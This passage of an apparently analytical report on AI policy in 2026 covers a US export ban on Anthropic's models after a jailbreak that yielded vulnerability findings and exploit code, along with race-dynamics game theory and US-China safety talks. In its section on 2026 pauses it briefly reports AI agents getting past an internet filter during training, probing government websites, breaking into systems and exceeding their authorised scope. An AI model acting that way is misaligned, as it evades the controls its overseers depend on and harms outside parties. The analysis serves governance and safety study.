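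The letter required government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the models. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. On its face, it would also have covered the British government's testers. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

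Each side blames the other for how quickly this happened. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem, and IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the administration calling the controls "a last resort". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The fix that eventually satisfied the government took about two weeks, so the demand to fix the model or withdraw it within 90 minutes was in effect a demand to withdraw it.

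### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

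If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift, because they could get the same help from other models. Anthropic is not neutral, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison in a few hours. The comparison also covered only the examples Amazon tried, and a determined attacker might have used the same method on harder targets where Fable was better than the other models. The NSA could have checked this on 12 June by running the method on problems that only Mythos-level models solve, but whether it did is not public.

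Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can discover them. Amazon's method might score 1 out of 5 on the first two if Anthropic's tests are right. It would probably score high on the others, since Anthropic says it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. If the scores were 1, 1, 5 and 5, they would average 3 out of 5, which sounds moderately serious, but multiplying them would give 25 out of a possible 625, or 4%, which sounds trivial. Anthropic's proposal left open how to combine the scores, so two officials could apply it to the same jailbreak and disagree about whether to intervene.

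The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised this in the conversations about Fable. But the suspicion would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The bypass doesn't explain that, because Mythos already had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners, who had no need to trick it. A rule about foreign nationals also makes more sense as a response to foreign access than to a faulty classifier. The simpler explanation, which the public evidence doesn't rule out, is that officials controlled both products because they contain the same model.

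### An option between nothing and a ban

Adding a middle option as a third choice in the earlier break-even calculation for safeguards shows how much that option is worth. Suppose a jailbreak would cause 1,000 units of harm if it turned out to be serious. Withdrawing the model costs 100 units and prevents 90% of the harm, while a better classifier costs 5 units and prevents 70%.

| Chance the jailbreak is serious | Expected loss, doing nothing | With a better classifier | With withdrawal |
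|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 6.5 | 100.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 105 |
| 20% | 200 | 65 | 120 |
| 60% | 600 | 185 | 160 |

If officials can only ignore the jailbreak or withdraw the model, they should withdraw it once the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds about 11%. If they can also ask for a better classifier, withdrawal is the best choice only above 47.5%. At a 20% chance, officials with only the first two options would withdraw the model, which has nearly twice the expected loss of asking for a better classifier.

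The result also depends on what other models can do. If attackers could get most of the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, withdrawing Fable might prevent 10% of the harm instead of 90%. Withdrawal would then be no better than doing nothing, even if the jailbreak were certain to be serious.

In the administration's defence, a temporary withdrawal protects people while Anthropic trains a classifier. But there were less disruptive ways to cover those two weeks. Anthropic could perhaps have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, which would have annoyed many programmers but let everyone else keep using Fable. Agreeing on such a measure takes preparation, which nobody had done.

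### Getting the models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and Fall held technical meetings with the company and other officials starting on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a deepening quarrel between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles, who had both taken part in the discussions that led to the order, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.

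On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. The figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work against new ones.

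In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, says Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. If Anthropic breaks these promises, the government would presumably respond with another letter.

This episode doesn't fit neatly into either kind of failure, because the warning arrived and the government acted within a day. The more serious worry is that it may discourage later warnings. Axios suggests that American companies may now hesitate to show off their strongest models. Outside testers might also hesitate to report flaws. After Amazon told the government about a flaw in a product from a company it had invested at least $13 billion in, the government took the product off the market. That gives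 the next investor who finds a flaw a reason to tell only the developer.

### Did the technical evaluations matter?

Transformer concludes that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. Most of the timeline supports this. The decision came after a chief executive called the treasury secretary, and CAISI's known meetings with Anthropic took place after the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order did not go through interagency review. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence and does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

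The best evidence on the other side comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau. At a House hearing in July, he denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said assessments were CAISI's job. Kessler was defending a decision he had taken part in, and he did not say that CAISI had recommended the order. His testimony still carries some weight because the members of Congress questioning him could ask CAISI for its records.

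His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is right, the centre's work on safeguards did not support a ban over a jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if Kessler meant tests of the underlying model's hacking ability. CAISI's findings would settle this, but officials had told the centre that month to stop publishing model assessments.

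Influence is better judged by whether a different result would have changed the decision than by who attended the meetings. If Amazon's researchers had found nothing, there would probably have been no order on 12 June, although the NSA might have obtained one later. Technical evidence therefore mattered, since Amazon's work and the NSA's check of it were both technical evaluations. But the order came even though broader government testing before launch had found the safeguards strong. "Little influence" is therefore a fair description of CAISI's part in imposing the controls, but it understates the role of technical evidence in general.

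Testing seems to have mattered more in lifting the restrictions, since the government approved Fable only after Anthropic produced a fix and CAISI tested it. But Bessent and Wiles were pressing for the same outcome, so it is impossible to tell whether the test result convinced officials or just gave them a respectable reason to settle.

### GPT-5.6

The administration treated OpenAI more gently. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and that the company complied but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Sam Altman said he did not like the idea of the government choosing customers. The government later approved a wider release.

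This was only a request, but by the end of June every developer had seen the same officials force a competitor's models offline, which made such a request hard to refuse. The request was also a much better use of a warning than the Fable order. A delay before general release is less disruptive than a recall, because most customers have not yet built anything on the model, and approved defenders can use it in the meantime.

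The delay had a weakness, because outsiders could not see what evidence would end it. METR's fairly reassuring judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol mostly concerned software tasks, so the government could reasonably have wanted separate evidence about hacking. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a minor role in this decision too.

### What the United States has now

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Fable letter. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. A May draft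 had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

Stanciuc reported that officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and began discussing next steps. Developers can ignore the framework without breaking any rule, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Commerce could still send the Fable letter because it relied on export law instead. Kessler has since said that companies know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's process. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but supported by substantial machinery.

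That threat may be weaker than it sounds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the Fable letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write export law for models that people use over the internet and courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, which left the letter's legality unresolved, though a company more willing to sue than Anthropic might get an answer.

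The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The second proposal would take little work and would have helped in the dispute over the Korean company, in which Anthropic and the government argued without a published definition of "trusted".

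The order has two larger gaps. It covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into networks would not qualify. It also does not specify what should happen if the tests show that a model is dangerous. The order makes the government more likely to receive a warning in time, but leaves officials to improvise the response, much as they did in June.

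The one-page White House accord of 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, asks the companies to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no enforceable federal requirement, according to a report relayed by IANS. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so it might in principle act against companies that publicly promise audits and then skip them, but that would be a slow way to deal with a dangerous model.

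On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office (Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

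The force should also examine how companies report AI-related breaches and how the government could respond better under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). This is probably its most useful task. In June, a serious warning reached the government because one executive happened to be on the phone with the right people. A single published address for such reports would be an improvement. But Clayton has stated a different priority, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

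### Britain, the European Union and China

| | What it asks of developers | What officials can do if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| US order and August framework | Offer models for classified hacking tests | Nothing under the order itself |
| White House accord | Controls, audits, a board committee | Nothing directly |
| US export-control letter | Get a licence before foreigners use the model | Civil and criminal penalties |
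| UK AISI | Cooperate with tests | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | Fines, restriction, recall |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Pass a security assessment before offering certain public services | Suspend the service |

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but its warnings can reach decision-makers more directly. Transformer notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, that a former AI chief at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director, and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. An American equivalent of Leung would have been in the room on the morning of 12 June. However, the arrangement depends on particular people, and a new prime minister could choose another adviser. It also only makes it more likely that someone hears and believes a warning. If a developer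 refused to delay a dangerous model, AISI could do little beyond advising ministers and publishing its results.

The European Union has written rules for more of the steps from warning to decision than any other government covered here. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one of them. A panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a formal alert about a model. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic took Fable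 offline.

The law therefore gives European officials the middle options that the Americans lacked. It also lets the Commission turn a developer's own proposals into binding commitments, similar to what Lutnick got from Anthropic by letter. The obvious weakness is speed. The Commission consults member states' representatives before it evaluates a model, and a jailbreak could easily spread before a process with hearings and deadlines is finished. The Commission can also remove a model from the European market, but it can't stop people in California from using it, or stop someone outside Europe from using it to attack a European hospital.

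Chinese regulators have strong powers over AI, but these are aimed largely at controlling content rather than dangerous capabilities. Under interim measures from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and regulators can suspend services that break the rules. The accompanying standards deal mainly with what a model says, including political content. The measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover the internal systems that most worry American evaluators.

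Chinese official texts discuss the more extreme dangers. The second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems could rapidly improve their successors. Its publication there suggests that the party considers the subject fit for officials to study. But the article does not oblige any regulator to test for such a capability, and a Chinese official who received a warning about an unreleased model would probably have to improvise too. The official could still count on the company to obey, because the party can stop a domestic developer without relying on AI law.

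## Setting pace and safeguards when a rival's position is uncertain

The US government forced an American developer's models offline in June, and the Chinese government could do the same to a Chinese developer, but neither can make the other country wait. Anyone who slows down because of a danger in their own system has to guess how a rival will use the time, and estimates of a rival's position can be off by several months. Companies face the same problem with one another. Game theorists have built simple mathematical models of this choice, which are mainly useful for showing which mistakes about a rival do the most damage.

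### Trading safety for speed

Most later work builds on a model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

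A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking therefore gives the follower a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

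*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.25 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. If *e* falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.5. These figures are not forecasts, because the model measures a lead in units of the speed a developer would give up to be completely safe, and nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead into those units.

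Under the formula, a race can be made safer by widening the lead or by making losing less painful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examine the second approach in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, so that winning mattered less. If they pledged half the profits to causes they valued 60% as highly as keeping the money, *e* would in effect fall from 1 to 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.25 could then raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.40. The pledge would take effect only once every competitor had signed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. Governments would find such a pledge even harder to make, because a country cannot easily give away part of a military advantage.

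### What a misjudged lead costs

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams with full information make no mistakes about the lead. They do not work out what happens when the leader misjudges its lead, but we can do so using their rules. Suppose that *e* = 1 and the true lead is 0.25. The leader sets its safety level according to the lead it believes it has. The follower knows the true lead, sees the leader's choice, and responds.

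| Lead the leader believes it has | Safety it chooses | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Leader | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.25 | Leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | Follower | About 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | Follower | About 0.15 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Follower | About 0.50 | 50% |

A leader that believes its lead is 0.10 has overestimated the rival. It wins but gives up safety unnecessarily, since it would also have won with a safety level of 0.25. A leader that believes its lead is 0.40 has underestimated the rival, which wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.15. If the leader believes its lead is 0.75, it takes so many precautions that the follower can overtake it with a safety level of about 0.50, twice the level that a correct estimate would have produced.

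In this example, a leader that underestimates its rival therefore loses the race, but the outcome is not always less safe. With *e* = 1, the winner is safer than under a correct estimate whenever the leader believes its lead is more than double its true size. A slight underestimate is the most dangerous mistake, because the follower then has to abandon almost all precautions to win. Overestimating the rival always lowers safety.

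A leader that cares mostly about winning has a reason to assume the rival is close, as American planners did with Soviet missiles. That assumption raises the risk of disaster for everyone else. When enmity (*e*) is lower, slightly underestimating the rival reduces safety by less. At *e* = 0.5, a leader that believes its lead is 0.26 loses to a follower with a safety level of 0.27. With a correct estimate, the leader would win with a safety level of 0.50.

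These results depend on the leader choosing only once. If it noticed the follower overtaking and cut its own safety in response, the two would end up back at 0.25. Real developers can respond when a rival releases a model, though they may learn about its internal models too late. It is realistic for the follower to know more than the leader, since American companies disclose more than Chinese ones.

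### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that teams can be safer when they know less. In this part of the model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Conditions | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
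|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% chance of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

If two teams know they are level, each can be sure that a little recklessness would win the race, but a team that knows nothing about its position cannot. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, so disaster is likely only if both are weak. As the last row shows, full information can be safer than partial information when both μ and enmity are low.

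This would be a bad argument for closing government testing centres. In the paper's safest case, developers do not know their own capabilities, which they need to know to choose safeguards. The ignorant teams in the model also have accurate beliefs about the odds, whereas real officials without test results may believe the latest headline, such as Axios' claim that America's lead was gone. Rendall and colleagues point to a danger that the race model omits. Two countries that disagree about which is stronger may go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning.

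*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level, and that safety becomes easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. It cites *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) and the work of Armstrong and colleagues in support.

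### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two countries would ever choose to stop developing superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. Each either races, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and eliminates that risk. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. Racing against a country that has paused is worth an extra 0.15 of lead. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *C*, which can be much larger than 1. A country that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

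If one country pauses, the other does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1,

where *q* is the chance that the country now deciding would lose if both paused. For two level rivals, *q* is 0.5. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. A mutual pause is therefore stable if both think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Doubling σ lowers the figure to about 0.8, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race.

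The paper's other formulas give the rest of this table, again with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Leader's advantage | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

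Misjudging the lead can change the best decision here too. If *C* is 2, a leader that is 0.1 ahead should race, but one that is 0.2 ahead should pause even though the follower will not. The second leader still wins about 62% of the time if it pauses, and pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. If it mistook its lead for 0.1, it would race and be worse off by its own standards.

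The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. But more recently, in November 2026, President Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he added that it needed careful watching.

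### What players did in simulated races

Unlike these models, simulation games let people bluff, negotiate and change their minds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and their AI companies. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours. An outside specialist then questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

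Companies usually ended up racing. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation usually came only after a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Even when players agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

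In many games, several teams reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. In others, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the first team to finish has won, whereas in the games that team could still be attacked. If that risk is realistic, a small lead is worth less than the race model assumes, and alarming the rival is more dangerous.

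The games are weak evidence of how real governments would behave. The players did not hold the offices they portrayed, and the findings come from the recollections of facilitators who help run the game. The game also cannot show how likely a race is, because it starts from race-like conditions and aims partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks. It is more useful for identifying problems that an agreement would have to solve, such as the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets, which was one of the most common events across all the games.

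### What the models leave out

In both models, a team's speed has no effect on its rival's ability. But if Chinese progress depends partly on copying, an American company that speeds up also gives its followers more to copy, and a two-month American pause would shorten the lead by less than two months.

The models also rest on the assumption that all safety measures slow development, but many take little time. Stronger protection of model weights makes theft harder, which protects the lead as well as the public. A company can train misuse classifiers while other staff work on the next model. Long tests before release, limits on what agents may do during training, and halting a run all take more time. A company that says it has no time for safety because rivals are close should explain which of these measures it means.

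Finally, in both models, disaster is a single event that ruins everybody. The harms seen in 2026 were smaller and fell mostly on outsiders, so developers have less reason to avoid them than the models suggest.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 resembles the leader's strategy in the race model. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

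The condition has a reasonable purpose, since a developer that stops alone among close rivals may hand the lead to a less careful company. But if every leading developer adopted it, none would pause when they were close, which is when the models predict the most corner-cutting. The condition therefore works best alongside a joint agreement to slow down. Dario Amodei called for industry coordination on pace in September, seven months after his company adopted the new policy.

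Anthropic also has to judge how large its lead is. Published estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag ranged from two to eight months, so a company that required a four-month lead could justify either decision by choosing a benchmark that supported it. The nearest competitor may also be American, in which case China's position is irrelevant. Anthropic could make the condition much more credible by stating in advance which rivals count, which tests it will use and how many months ahead it must be for the lead to be significant.

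OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Outsiders can check this condition more easily because a release is public, whereas a lead is an estimate. The condition also makes some sense for misuse, since refusing to help criminals prevents little harm if they can already download an equally capable model. The argument fails for accidents. A reckless release in Beijing does not make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break into somebody's servers, so it gives OpenAI no reason to relax its controls on training.

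### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, and the reported reasons concerned its own systems rather than its lead over rivals. Besides the two-week pause in August, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

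OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The problem was how the model tended to behave, so a capability score alone would not have justified the decision. A company that shelves a release gives up revenue but does not necessarily slow its research, because it can keep learning from the model internally if its controls are good enough.

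Competitors slowed down too. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, although Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

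These decisions count against a simple reading of the race model, in which close rivals cut corners until one of them wins. However, the pauses with known lengths were short: two weeks is about 7% of a seven-month lead, or 11% of a four-month one. The companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since an agent that attacks outsiders can bring lawsuits, lost customers and another letter from the Commerce Department. Their restraint is weak evidence of whether they would accept a six-month delay over a danger the public had not yet seen.

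### Spending a lead or protecting it

American officials who favour speed argue that a short lead is a reason to move quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This argument has a good defensive version. The companies that got Mythos Preview early had time to fix flaws because attackers did not yet have a similar model, and a shorter lead would have given them less time.

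But this benefit came from using the lead to delay general release. A country that develops a capability first and immediately releases it to everyone gives its defenders no head start. The argument for speed therefore supports reaching a capability early more than releasing it quickly. Even developing it early is dangerous if agents can escape during training.

Those who favour a slower pace regard the lead as time to spend on safety. Whether another month is worth spending depends on what it achieves. Suppose it lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d*, raises the chance of losing the lead by *r*, and a catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as losing the lead. The month is worth spending if

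*r* < *kd*.

If a one-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and catastrophe is 10 times as bad as losing the lead (*k* = 10), the delay is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 10 points to the chance of losing the lead. Someone who thinks losing to China would be as bad as the catastrophe (*k* = 1) would accept less than one point. With a seven-month lead, the first month of delay probably adds very little to the chance of losing it, while the seventh could eliminate the lead.

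A developer that is unsure of its lead over a rival should plan around the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI's estimates of China's lag since 2023 average seven months but range from four to 14. An American developer that spent three months on safety would have stayed ahead even at the shortest lag, if the rival kept its usual pace. One that spent six months because the average was seven would sometimes have fallen behind. The developer could also commit to one month at a time, checking the rival's newest releases before each extension.

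Haste can also affect what the rival does. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, American haste, justified by fear of a race, could start one. The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a path towards superintelligence backed by investments of more than $53 billion. One company's ambition is not necessarily state policy, but a government planning for the worst would be unlikely to ignore it.

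### US–China talks after the Shenzhen summit

Talks could lower the risk by reducing each side's fear of losing, which is *e* in the race model. Former American officials say the talks also give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In the race model, precise knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk, but knowledge of how the other side tests and controls its models does not have this drawback.

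Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks, and they agreed in Washington in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue that month, according to Taiwanese news outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The two sides agreed that the channel would handle major AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

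Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. They announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

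Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. His account may well be accurate, but an unwritten promise described by one side is easy to reinterpret.

UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* says that the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress has made it harder for Trump to keep his promises. Trump has also said that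 the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so a binding limit on development looks unlikely soon.

### What the two sides could verify

Exchanging testing practices requires the least trust. American and Chinese testers could run the same tests on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and compare scores. If the results differed, they could look for the reason without either side revealing an unreleased system. This would show whether both sides could measure the same thing, though it would not prove that either country tests its secret models properly.

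The incident channel requires an agreed definition of an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A workable rule might require an alert whenever an AI agent from one country enters a computer system in the other without permission. Each government would also have to ensure that its developers noticed and reported such events, because otherwise a lack of alerts would be weak evidence that none had occurred. OpenAI, for example, at first failed to notice the Hugging Face break-in.

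A limit on large training runs would require much more intrusive checks, because each side would want to count chips, monitor power use at large sites and inspect suspicious ones. These checks need to catch a violation before it changes who is ahead. If they had a 20% chance of detecting a hidden run each month, they would catch it within two months 36% of the time and within seven months 79% of the time. A country with a larger lead can therefore tolerate slower checks.

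The checks may not have to be perfect. In Roussel and colleagues' model with *C* = 2 and a lead of 0.1, the follower's expected payoff is 0.27 if both pause, 0.34 if it secretly races while the leader pauses, and −0.07 if both race. If the leader resumes racing whenever it catches the follower early enough, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 18%. For a follower that worries less about catastrophe (*C* = 1), that threshold rises to about 47%. A 36% chance of detection would deter the first follower but not the second, so the United States would need to know how seriously Chinese leaders take the danger as well as how many chips they have.

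False alarms would cause trouble even if both sides kept to the agreement. If there is a 5% chance each month of a misleading sign of a violation, there is a 46% chance of at least one within a year. The agreement would need a quick way to settle accusations, such as an inspection on request, or the first false alarm could end it.

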